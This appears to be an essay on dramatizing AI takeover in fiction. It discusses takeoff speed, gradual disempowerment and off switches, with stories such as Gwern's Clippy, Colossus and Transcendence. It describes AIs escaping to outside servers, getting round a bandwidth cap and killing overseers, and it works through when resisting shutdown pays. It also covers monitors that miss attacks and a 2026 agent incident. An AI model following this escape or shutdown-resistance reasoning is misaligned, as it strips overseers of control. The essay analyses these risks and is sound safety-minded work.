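Revealing the deception is the hardest distortion to avoid. Hitchcock warned that an audience kept in suspense gets angry if it never gets relief, so a thriller has good reason to let someone uncover the lie while there is still time to act. In *Upgrade*, Grey doesn't uncover it in time, but the audience still learns the truth. Outside fiction, people can report only the deceptions they have caught, and nobody knows how many they have missed. A film could leave its audience with the same uncertainty by ending after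 a machine passes its last test, without showing whether it deserved to pass.

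## Pacing a takeover that is over quickly

After a deceptive machine passes its last test, it may complete its takeover within hours of starting. A second act needs several rounds in which the hero tries something and the opponent responds. Each round takes time, because the hero has to notice what has happened, work out what it means and do something about it. If the takeover ends while people are still noticing it, the writer has no material for a second act.

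### How fast is fast?

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long they last.

| Bostrom's class | Duration | What people could do | Plot it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt as it happens | A family saga |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond in a hurry | A thriller or a series |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on whatever they had already prepared | One without a conventional second act |

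Of the fast class, he writes in *Superintelligence* that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

Definitions of a fast takeoff vary. The researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and several months is long enough for a film's plot. Takeoff is also different from takeover. A system could take three years to become dangerous and then seize control in an afternoon, which would give a writer a long build-up but still no struggle to show.

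The contest is even shorter for the humans if the system thinks faster than they do. Suppose it thinks 100 times faster, and a government holds an eight-hour crisis meeting about it. By the time the ministers vote on a response, the system has had the equivalent of 800 hours, or about 33 days, to improve its plan.

But a plan involves more than thinking. Suppose one takes 30 days of thought at human speed and 10 days of waiting for deliveries. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the 30 days to about seven hours, but the deliveries still take 10 days. The plan shrinks from 40 days to a little over 10, so the machine finishes it less than four times faster. A writer can set scenes during those 10 days.

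### Is a fast takeoff realistic?

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his model in one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system does, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, steady progress becomes exponential. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall, if anything, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

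The post disputes the argument, using Google to show how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only about 1.0005 times as fast. The loop becomes powerful only when a product helps with nearly everything its makers do. The example was reassuring when the post came out, but is less so now that AI systems write much of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research.

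Another of Bostrom's reasons has held up less well. He suggests that a human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A commenter below the post asks why it wouldn't have read most of the internet on the way to human level. Developers have since trained models on enormous amounts of web text well before those models matched people at everything, so they have already used much of this boost.

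Kevin Kelly, whom the post cites, makes much the same objection as Lee, that slower processes would hold up even a very fast thinker. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a jump from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman AI within days or hours "simply absurd", because science and engineering projects don't work that quickly. It also cites the "slow but steady" progress of AI over 60 years. By contrast, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks, partly because nobody has established a minimum time for reaching superhuman ability, though the lack of a known minimum only means that a fast takeoff can't be ruled out.

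Progress in 2025 and 2026 was not slow, but models improved over weeks and months, from one release to the next, and nobody has seen one go from subhuman to superhuman overnight. This fits Bostrom's moderate class best. It doesn't rule out a faster takeoff later, because people still take part in the research loop, and the estimates cited in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan leave open whether the loop would speed up or fade without them. The pace of an attack is a separate question, and in the OpenAI break-in of 2026 the agents spent days on the attack. A writer can therefore plausibly spread a takeover over several weeks, and can defend a single night as possible, though not as the most likely case.

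### Finding out too late

Arthur C. Clarke dealt with the missing second act by having his characters discover the takeover after it had succeeded. In his short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), every telephone in the world rings at once one day in 1975. Satellites have linked the telephone networks, whose switches now work like the neurons of a brain, and the ringing is the newborn mind's cry of pain. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the journalist John Markoff, who describes a network that acts "like a newborn baby" and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The characters decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites have stopped responding to commands from the ground.

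Clarke replaces the fight with an investigation. Each new failure is a clue, but the characters solve the mystery too late to use the answer. Unlike a war story, this plot accurately shows that nobody is warned in time and that the machine has already prevented people from switching it off.

When a takeover is over this quickly, nothing the characters do matters. Readers will accept that for a few pages, but a film audience might feel cheated after two hours. Clarke's network also has no training and no goal that anyone tried to give it. It wakes up because it has become big enough, so the only precaution a reader could learn from the story is not to connect the telephones. A writer could keep Clarke's structure and change the cause. Engineers tracing a series of odd failures could discover the goal their system actually learned, and find out in the same scene that the system has been running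 on someone else's computers for days.

### Telling the story at the machine's speed

A takeover that is too quick to have a middle act for the human characters can still have one if the story follows the AI, because a machine can do a lot in a week. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, used this in the 2022 short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, whose headings run from "1 Second" and "1 Minute" to "1 Century". Most of the story is under "1 Week", which has a heading for each day, and the last three headings have almost nothing under them.

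A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight training run, HQU, because a reviewer wants error bars for his paper. While he sleeps, HQU works out that it would get far more reward if it controlled the computers that set the reward. It copies itself to a badly secured server and becomes Clippy, named after an evil AI in a text it has read.

The story then has a second act because Clippy needs money and computing power. On Friday it finds a flaw in a cryptocurrency, creates coins for itself, and spends the proceeds on computing power. On Sunday it finds a bug that lets it into a billion devices. On Monday it ruins the reputations of researchers who have begun to study the attack. By Wednesday people have taken one copy apart and understood what it is. On Thursday they start shutting down parts of the internet, but a much stronger version of Clippy comes online the same day.

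Gwern also gives Clippy a reason to hurry. There is only one copy of it, and it can't tell whether its makers are already hunting for it, so it moves fast, even though a stealthy approach over years or decades would have better odds if nobody had noticed the escape. Nobody is looking for it. The researcher is asleep, and the change in HQU is too small to stand out on the graphs. The narrator calls this the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes. The short timescale therefore comes from what Clippy doesn't know, which is much better than a quick strike added for shock.

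The technique leaves the story without a human hero. The researcher appears mostly in brackets, where he oversleeps, loses money on the cryptocurrency and argues with strangers online. These scenes are funny, but nothing he does after the first evening affects the outcome. The machine's scenes are full of technical language that many readers won't follow, and a film would have to turn it into pictures or give Clippy a voice.

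Readers who follow Clippy's plans through a week of the story also start to treat its setbacks as a hero's, and they may forget that it isn't a person. Gwern is aware of the opposite mistake of thinking a machine can't be dangerous unless it has a mind like ours. Near the end, the narrator insists at length that Clippy only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds, "The deaths, however, are real."

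The plot also depends on a piece of luck, which is fair in a story but would make a forecast less credible. HQU is about a hundredth the size of the largest system in the story, so a reader may wonder why no bigger model escaped first. Gwern explains that unusually large training batches made HQU more stable, and that it "had a bit of luck".

### Telling it afterwards

A takeover that lasts minutes can still fill a novel made up of what people recorded before and after it. Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011) opens at the end of a war against an AI called Archos. A soldier, Cormac Wallace, finds a black cube containing the history of the war, and the rest of the book is his account of its recordings.

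The attack, which the survivors call Zero Hour, is very quick. Driverless cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash and lifts drop people to their deaths. But Wilson first covers the months before it, when a household robot attacks the staff of a frozen yogurt shop and a doll attacks a congresswoman's daughter. The characters think these are malfunctions, while the reader, who knows a war is coming, suspects that something is testing how people react. Telling the story in retrospect lets a writer build suspense before anyone in the story knows there is anything to fear.

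This is also close to how people learn about fast events in real life, as with OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 break-in.

The drawback is that somebody has to survive to tell the story. Wilson's survivors also win, so Archos has to become much easier to beat. It overwhelms civilization almost at once, then fights a war for years and loses when a robot on the human side destroys its antenna and the computer it runs on, in a bunker in Alaska. An AI that could take over the world's cars and planes in one day should have been able to keep a spare copy of itself. A writer can avoid this problem by telling the story through documents that stop abruptly, such as a folder of emails, because they can exist without a human victory.

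*Robopocalypse* is being developed as a television series after years of failed attempts to film it. Spry (2026, *Oscar winners Ron Howard and Akiva Goldsman reunite for 'Robopocalypse' TV series*) reports that Howard will direct the pilot and Goldsman will run the show. Steven Spielberg's company had bought the book for a film, and Michael Bay later became involved, but script problems, scheduling conflicts and the enormous budget stopped the film. The series had no broadcaster when the German site scifiscene published *Nach Spielbergs Aus* that November.

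Begeek's *Robopocalypse revient en série, et c’est peut-être mieux ainsi* (2026) argues that a series suits the book better than a two-hour film, which would compress the stories of the several people the book follows until their paths meet. That is probably right about the characters, but a series also gives the producers a reason to prolong the war, since each season needs more conflict, and the war is the least plausible part of the book. The series would be more accurate if they used the extra hours to show the months before Zero Hour.

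### Staying in the laboratory

If humans lose their influence once the takeover starts, a writer can end the story there and set the drama in the laboratory beforehand, while events still move at human speed and people's decisions matter. *Ex Machina* does this and ends almost as soon as Ava gets out.

Another such story begins on Gwern's first page. Regulations require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for very large training runs. The researcher is glad that his run is below the threshold, because a month's delay would make him miss the deadline for answering his reviewer. A film could spend an hour on that evening. He has a goal, an opponent and a deadline, and the audience knows, though he doesn't, that this is the last decision anyone will make in time.

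The drawback is that the audience can lose sight of the machine. In a scene from *The Company Man*, a satirical short story about the AI industry, a woman explains to the narrator why concern for shrimp divides her movement, while he tries to hide how dazzled he is by her. The scene sketches a subculture sharply, and all its tension comes from his wish to impress her. A whole film of such scenes would teach viewers a lot about the people but might leave them unsure what the danger was. The writer needs to establish early what a bad decision would lead to, so that an argument about a test schedule feels like more than office politics.

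### Giving the machine a limit

The remaining option is to keep the contest and slow the AI down. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do this with Sable, the AI they invented for a nonfiction book. Slowing the AI down can be realistic, because real systems have limits too, but it is also the easiest technique to abuse. If an AI breaks into every bank in the first act and can't get through a locked door in the third, viewers will rightly conclude that the writer weakened it to save the hero.

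The story must explain why the machine is limited before the plot depends on that limit. This stops the writer from inventing a weakness at the climax. It also lets the characters plan around the limit and the audience judge their plans.

Gwern's story limits an AI's speed in a believable way and explains the limit before it affects the plot. LevAIthan is a government supercomputer that might have stopped Clippy. Its builders wanted to be able to check everything it did, so they divided it into many models, each less capable than a person, that communicate in a form people can read. Humans randomly replace some of the models. This design makes the system safe but terribly slow at full power. After most of a day, LevAIthan tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They don't have the authority, so they run it again to make sure. Clippy destroys it during the second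 run.

A writer could put a limit of this kind on the misaligned system instead. In the story, HQU's files take up 50 terabytes, and it escapes in one night because nobody has restricted the connection. If the laboratory had capped its outgoing line at 100 megabits per second, copying the files (4 × 10¹⁴ bits) would have taken 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. The guards would have had that long to notice the steady outgoing traffic, and HQU would have had a reason to distract them.

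The machine would look for a way around the cap, and the writer should let it find one. Later in Gwern's story, Clippy makes versions of itself that are 1% the size and only 1% less capable. A copy that small would take about 11 hours to send over the same line. If the machine discovers how to do this on day 20, the guards have until the next morning instead of another 26 days. This gives the second act the reversal it needs, and it is fair as long as an engineer has mentioned compression in the first act.

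## Showing a catastrophe that has no single moment

A fast takeover ends too soon to give a story a second act. Humans could also lose control of AI slowly, over years, through millions of decisions that seem sensible to the people making them. A story about that has time for a second act, but there may be no escape, attack or villain to put in it.

### Two accounts of a slow loss

The first half of Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) starts with a voter called Bob. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But it can't use trial and error to help him figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether that help worked.

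Machine learning widens this gap, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for improving anything people can measure. So people choose measurable targets to represent what they care about, such as fewer complaints to the police as a stand-in for safety. This works at first. Later, the police system keeps complaints down by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People notice and repair the target, but eventually the systems become too complicated for people to reason about, and the repairs depend on AI systems that also pursue something measurable. By then, millions of systems resist any large reform, because it would lower their scores. People do get richer for a while, and Christiano doubts there will be "any discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

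*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that these institutions can't run without people. A government funded by income tax needs citizens healthy enough to work, and a general needs soldiers who will follow orders.

AI weakens institutions' dependence on people by becoming a cheaper or better substitute for them in one role after another, including making decisions, producing art and keeping people company. Whoever makes each replacement gains from it, and people who refuse tend to lose their place to people who don't. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them. The effects also spread, because companies without staff can spend more on lobbying, and a government that taxes those companies can more easily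 ignore its citizens. People may still be getting richer while their share of influence shrinks, so they can lose much of that influence before anyone feels the loss.

Both accounts work without a scheming machine. Christiano's AI systems pursue badly chosen scores, while those in *Gradual Disempowerment* could do exactly what their owners ask. In the second account, institutions have stopped serving people, and calling that "misalignment" uses the word more broadly than usual. A writer who wants a faulty machine at the centre of the story will find Christiano's version easier to use.

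### Why no scene contains the cause

Suppose a film shows Christiano's police department. An officer sees on a chart that complaints have fallen again and goes home happy. Nothing in the room looks wrong, because the harm comes from the same thing happening in thousands of offices. In the comments below his essay, Christiano adds that developers could probably train AI systems to do things that look acceptable to people on video, and that the videos would "still look fine" after society had gone badly wrong. This is a serious problem for a film-maker, who has only video to work with.

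Each step in a gradual catastrophe looks reasonable. If a family hands 5% of its remaining decisions to an AI system every year, after 14 years it makes fewer than half of its own decisions (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). But in the fourteenth year it gives up only about half as many decisions as it did in the first, so a writer who chose that year as the turning point would be dramatizing a smaller change than in any earlier year.

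No character can refuse on everyone's behalf to hand control to AI. Suppose companies that keep humans in charge start with half of an economy's output, and the other companies' output grows 10% a year relative to theirs. After *t* years, the share held by the companies that refused is 1/(1 + 1.1ᵗ), which is about 13% after 20 years and 5% after 30, even if nobody tries to defeat them. A law binding every company would change the result, but Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind other countries in a similar way.

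Writers on pollution and war have faced this difficulty for decades. Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) defines slow violence as harm that happens gradually and out of sight, and that people usually don't regard as violence. The United States tested 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. A film could easily show the explosions, but it would have more trouble showing their effects in the 1980s, when parents there were still having babies so badly deformed that they lived only a few hours. Nixon writes that such disasters "star nobody" and lack a tidy ending. He thinks writers need symbols that give the harm a shape, and plots that make those symbols urgent.

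Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) cites Thom Davies's point that the people hit by slow harm usually notice it, even if nobody powerful listens. A writer could follow someone who loses early, such as a translator whose work dries up while her friends are still enjoying the new tools. But unlike poisoned water, disempowerment may make people comfortable instead of ill, so those losing the most might see nothing to complain about.

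### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar forecast show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Both forecasts include feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. People organize, and they sometimes resist something simply because they feel pushed into it. They also act on what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

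This objection is useful to a writer, because strikes, bans and elections make good scenes, but it is less damaging to the forecasts. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks most will be badly aimed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist. The disagreement is over whether resistance would change the outcome, and Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as suggestions rather than proof. A story can show a real fight that fails for the reason given in the forecasts. For example, a city's residents could vote to keep human managers, and its employers could then move to the next city.

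The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the slide is gradual only by comparison with a sudden takeover, and might take just a few years. Christiano concedes in comments that the first half of his essay is misleading on this point. He expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps about a year after things went off the rails. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, had complained that readers thought the scenario involved no robot armies. Christiano answered that he had concentrated on the last period in which people could still have prevented the disaster. A screenwriter will be tempted to skip that period and start with the robot takeover.

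### Letting something small stand for the whole

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) uses one relationship to represent a whole society. Theodore, who writes other people's personal letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. She sorts his email, makes him laugh and gets his letters accepted by a publisher, which are all things a viewer might want too. Late in the film, on the steps of a subway station, Theodore notices that the people passing him are all talking to their devices, and he asks Samantha if she is talking to anyone else. She answers that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

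The audience briefly sees the scale of the change, but the film treats the number as a betrayal of Theodore. It barely covers the company that sold him Samantha, or who makes decisions in a city full of such couples. Then all the operating systems leave, and Theodore goes to find a human friend. In accounts of slow catastrophe, by contrast, the machines stay because too many institutions depend on them.

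Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) puts what is left of humanity on one ship. Nobody conquered the passengers, but for centuries they have sat in floating chairs and watched screens while robots do all the work. The film shows the whole decline in a row of captains' portraits. Each captain is fatter than the last, and AUTO, the autopilot, is a little closer behind him. The shot takes a few seconds, needs no dialogue, and may be the best image of gradual disempowerment in any popular film.

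But the film also has a climax, in which the captain decides to go home and AUTO stops him. The blogger myndrws (2023), in *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E*, reads this as misalignment because AUTO overrides the captain's direct order to follow an earlier one. The captain stands up and flips AUTO's switch, and the ship returns to Earth. Unlike a ship, a civilization has no wheel and no one entitled to steer it. The duel also draws attention away from Buy n Large, the company behind the ship. *Human crisis*, a post on an Emory University course blog, returns attention to the company when it asks whether AUTO is really the villain.

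E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) has no villain. People live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine supplies everything they need. The story is set mostly in the room of one woman, Vashti. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, hardly anyone objects, because hardly anyone still goes there. A Central Committee announces such changes but doesn't cause them, and nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole.

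Forster also dramatizes powerlessness. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is already talking to. She asks whether others have complained, and the committee refuses to answer. The conversation shows why she can't fix the problem or find allies. In time she comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. When the beds fail all over the world, people finally get angry and, like a film audience, immediately look for a villain, a man who is "trying to make himself king".

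The ending of Forster's "The Machine Stops" depends on the Machine breaking down. The communication system fails, the air goes bad and Vashti dies. This makes a powerful last scene, but it also suggests that the danger is unreliable machinery. If the Machine had worked perfectly, like the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", people would have lost just as much control, but nothing would have forced Vashti out of her room.

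In *Turn Left to Eden*, a short story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a woman wakes between visions of the end in a dark room with a cot and a visor. Most of the endings are sudden or violent, but in the one called "Continuous", the first sign is that the traffic lights disappear because the cars no longer need them. People work less and less, and life becomes "so seamless and convenient". One Thursday the trains crash, and everyone watches on a map as the ambulances stay beside the hospital, but nobody knows whom to call.

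The traffic lights make an excellent symbol because their disappearance looks like progress. The crash is another borrowed ending, although it resembles the second half of Christiano's essay, in which one shock sets off a chain of failures in automated systems. Another fragment has no breakdown. In it, the last generation sits on the grass in white robes, wanting nothing, until machines called Carers lay out the final body. The scene is eerie, but it begins after people have lost everything, so readers never see how they lost it.

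The visor lets the story show several futures side by side. This partly addresses Wei Dai's worry, raised in the comments on Christiano's essay, that readers will assume the risk in one vivid story is the only one. But the woman can take the visor off and return to a world that hasn't ended yet, so the story hides how permanent each loss would be.

### Choosing whose life to follow

Christiano later wrote a longer account of a slow failure, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and warned at the top that he didn't intend it to be "a particularly great story". He was still working out what he expected to happen. A writer who wants drama has to choose a character whose life shows the change.

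A writer can follow a single household for many years. Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* follows a lonely man who buys augmented reality glasses but leaves the AI assistant off because the thought of it watching him makes him shudder. He turns it on because his other apps frustrate him. Later he adds a program that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, then a brain scanner, then an implant. Each purchase solves a real problem for him. By the end, he and his wife have given up their bodies and merged into one mind.

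Ngo tells this as a happy story, and it could well be one. A writer could keep nearly every scene and make it a tragedy by changing who controls the computers the couple run on. Focusing on one household makes each choice easy to understand but hides the competition outside it, so viewers may conclude that the family could have stopped at any time. Showing a neighbour who stops and then can't find work would correct that impression.

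A writer can also link several characters who each see one part of the change. The characters below are invented, based on three of Christiano's examples.

| Character | What the AI system is trying to improve | What the character sees | What viewers see in another storyline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police chief | The number of complaints | Complaints fall every quarter | A shopkeeper's complaint never gets through |
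| A wealthy investor | Her belief that her money does good | Reports about schools she has paid for | A town where no new school has opened |
| A member of parliament | Voters' confidence in a new law | Letters of thanks | A family whom the law was supposed to help, and didn't |

Viewers can piece together what none of the characters can, so the police chief's cheerful meeting becomes tense once they recognize the shopkeeper's street on his map. This probably needs a series, because each storyline takes time to set up. Audiences used to thrillers will expect the storylines to lead to one mastermind, so the writer should show early that there isn't one. For example, the three systems could come from rival companies and get in each other's way.

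The remaining option is to start late, with a character who has to work out what people lost. BlueDot Impact's summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* opens by placing you in 2040 with plenty of money, personalized entertainment and charming AI companions, and you only gradually realize that you have no power to do anything in the world. Starting late gives the writer a mystery and an investigator. But someone who grew up in 2040 may not miss a power she never had, and if she suddenly delivers a speech about freedom, it will sound like the writer talking.

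The protagonist needs something to compare her life with. While clearing out her grandmother's flat, she might find the minutes of a residents' meeting where forty people argued for three hours about moving a bus stop. At first she thinks it's funny, but then she tries to remember when anyone last needed her agreement.

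## Ending the story when the plug cannot be pulled

A story about slow decline can end quietly, but most films about dangerous AI end when someone switches the machine off. In *2001*, Bowman shuts HAL down by hand. The technology site Verdict describes two newer examples. In *T.I.M.*, the heroine stops a destructive robot with a safe phrase, and in *Atlas*, Jennifer Lopez's character outwits an AI that plans to kill half of humanity.

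This ending suits a conventional plot because it resolves the question raised in the first act and gives the hero something to do at the climax. Viewers don't need to have understood what the machine wanted. Verdict adds that such endings are comforting because they suggest that humanity can prevail if anything goes wrong.

Safety researchers object to that message. It implies that nobody needs to get the machine's goal right, because someone can always switch it off later. And a machine clever enough to threaten the world would have anticipated the switch long before the hero reached for it.

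### When resisting shutdown pays

Whether a machine gains by resisting shutdown depends on its chance of success. In this invented example, a machine values continuing its task at 100 and being switched off at 0. It values a failed attempt to resist at −20, because people who catch it might build a successor to undo its work. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected value of resisting is 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 20. Submitting is worth 0, so the machine gains by resisting if *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%.

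The machine submits when resisting has a 10% chance of success, because the expected value is −8, but fights when the chance rises to 20% and the expected value to 4. A treacherous turn works the same way: a machine that lets a technician switch it off in the first act and attacks him in the third may have had the same goal throughout.

If a machine manages to prevent its own shutdown only 20% of the time, the humans can beat it without the writer making it stupid.

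The threshold depends on what the machine values and what it expects to happen after the shutdown.

| What changes | Value of submitting | Value of failing | Resists if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −20 | 17% |
| Failure costs it far more | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| It expects people to restart it and let it finish most of the task | 60 | −20 | 67% |
| It values accepting shutdown as much as its task | 100 | −20 | Never |

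The first row depends on the assumptions that the machine cares about a long task, that shutdown would end the task for good, and that the machine places no value on obeying. A system that only wanted to finish its current answer would have much less reason to fight shutdown. Developers would like to build the machine in the last row, but they can't yet be sure that training has given a system the preference described there.

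### *Transcendence* and *Colossus*

Most of *Transcendence* (2014) builds up an opponent that nobody could plausibly switch off. Anti-technology terrorists shoot an AI researcher, Will Caster, with a polonium-laced bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a quantum computer, which she then connects to the internet. Over the next two years, the uploaded Will builds a laboratory under a desert town and invents particles that heal people but also let him control them. He spreads into networked computers worldwide.

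Will's friend Max helps to write a virus that would destroy Will, along with most of the world's technology. Evelyn infects herself with it, hoping he will upload her mind and the virus with it. He detects the virus immediately. But an artillery attack has wounded Evelyn and destroyed much of his power supply, so he can either heal her or upload the virus, and one of the terrorists is threatening to kill Max. Evelyn asks Will to save Max. Will uploads the virus, and he and Evelyn die as the power goes out around the world.

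The blackout is the most convincing part of this ending, because people can't remove a system that runs on everything without losing a great deal else. But a machine that has spread across the world's networks suddenly depends on one building's power supply, a limit the film hasn't prepared the audience for. The plan to trick Will also fails. He dies because he cares about Evelyn and Max, which makes him a poor example of a misaligned machine, and the same plan would be useless against a system that cared about neither.

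In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the machine wins. Charles Forbin has designed Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. The computer sits inside a mountain with its own reactor, so that no enemy can interfere with it. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the emotionless, arrogant Colossus with the "neurotic HAL".

Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines start to communicate in a language no human can follow. When their governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the link. Forbin arranges to meet Guardian's designer in secret, and the machines have the designer killed. Forbin then persuades Colossus to leave him unwatched with a colleague who pretends to be his mistress, so that the two can plot. Programmers try to overload Colossus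 during a routine test, and it has them shot. Meanwhile, technicians have begun replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, but Colossus has been watching them, and it detonates two missiles as a warning. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and the film ends with his answer, "Never!"

The protections meant to keep an enemy from disabling Colossus work just as well against its makers. This explains a missing off switch much better than a locked door or a broken button would, because the designers made Colossus hard to disable on purpose.

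Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?* praises *Colossus* for breaking the pattern in which humans regain control. It includes *Ex Machina* among the films that mostly follow that pattern, even though Ava escapes. The article argues that a modern AI system wouldn't need missiles, because if the electricity grid and the communications networks depended on it, shutting it down would shut them down too. A writer could end a story with a minister who has a working off switch. An official reads her a list of what will stop if she uses it, starting with the water pumps. She asks for a day to think, and by then the list has grown because more services depend on the system.

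Producers may worry that audiences won't pay to see humans lose. *Colossus*, in which they do, took only about $309,000 at the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked, against a budget of $2 million. But it had no big stars, and *Transcendence*, which starred Johnny Depp and ended with the machine's death, also lost money.

### The missing second try

In most thrillers the hero fails partway through, learns why and comes back with a better plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment doesn't allow this because it has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is powerful enough to take over if its goal is wrong. Developers can correct mistakes with weaker systems, but a mistake with that system could leave nobody able to correct it.

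The shutdown calculation shows why tests on weaker systems may not predict how stronger ones will behave. Engineers could test the machine a hundred times while its chance of success is 10% and see it submit every time, without learning what it will do at 20%.

*Colossus* avoids this problem by putting the critical try at the start, when Forbin switches the machine on. Each of his later attempts fails and gets people killed. Colossus wants to rule people rather than replace them, so it keeps them alive, and their continued plotting gives the film a full second act. A writer whose machine has no use for people can't copy this structure as easily.

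The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that weaker systems provide warnings as well as practice. Developers who catch a weak system resisting shutdown can improve their alarms and shutdown procedures before they face a stronger one. This helps less if abilities jump suddenly, because the last warning might come from a system far too weak to try what the stronger one would.

### Could engineers simply stop it?

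Many engineers find the machines in films very easy to beat. Gomstyn and Jonker, writing for IBM, list ordinary precautions that would have ended most of the plots early. Geofencing, which keeps rental scooters out of parts of some cities, could have kept the robots of *Ex Machina* and *Subservience* at home. A remote switch could stop a robot guarding its own off button. Skynet couldn't have launched missiles from a computer with no outgoing connections. Ben Gelman, a data scientist at the security firm Sophos, says many robot films become "almost trivial" with modern geofencing, because a robot can't use software to change a circuit board.

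They are right about a robot with one body in one house. But Caleb reprograms the doors in *Ex Machina*, and someone in his position might have disabled a geofence too. Skynet's case is harder still, because the military built it to control weapons, and disconnecting it from them would have made it safe but useless. A writer can turn these precautions into plot by showing who removes them and what that person gains.

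Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency stops, automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). For an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, an emergency stop means interrupting what it is doing, according to the security researcher Nicolas Papernot in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). Papernot adds that whoever deployed the agent can stop it by cutting off its access to computing.

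A real case in September 2026 was less tidy. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after an agent in training first got a question through to an outside chatbot. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Stan describes no attempt by the agent to prevent this. The delay came from people and equipment, so the case is little evidence of whether a system would resist, but a system that did resist would have had about two and a half hours to do so.

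OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a faster method, in which a central system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the central system fails. But someone or something has to decide to stop the model first. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's staff pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

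A monitor also has to detect that something is wrong. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

Cutting the electricity is no easier. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials couldn't lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials would first have to find the computers the system was running on. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. If the companies wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

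That middle case would make a good climax. At three in the morning, a lawyer tries to persuade a judge to order a company to turn off a building, while the company's lawyer asks who will pay if the system turns out to be harmless. They could also argue over who should pull the switch, what it should shut off and when that would be justified, all of which are still unclear, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

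So a story about a system like today's can end with a successful shutdown without cheating, especially if the shutdown is late and clumsy.

### Four reasons people might survive

If people cannot unplug a more capable machine, a writer who wants them to survive needs another reason for their survival. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers four. It starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false. Scientific barriers or a ban could prevent extremely powerful AI. If it arrives, people could survive because its goals give it no reason to destroy them, or because they can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do.

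In a story where a scientific barrier stops AI progress, nobody has to save the world. For example, a company has borrowed billions on the promise that its next model will run every laboratory on Earth. The model turns out hardly better than the last one, and the chief scientist has to decide whether to tell the lenders. This could be a good comedy about money, but the barrier would have to stop AI at a fairly low level of ability. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems with only human-level ability could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and its weapons. They also think recent progress makes a lasting barrier unlikely.

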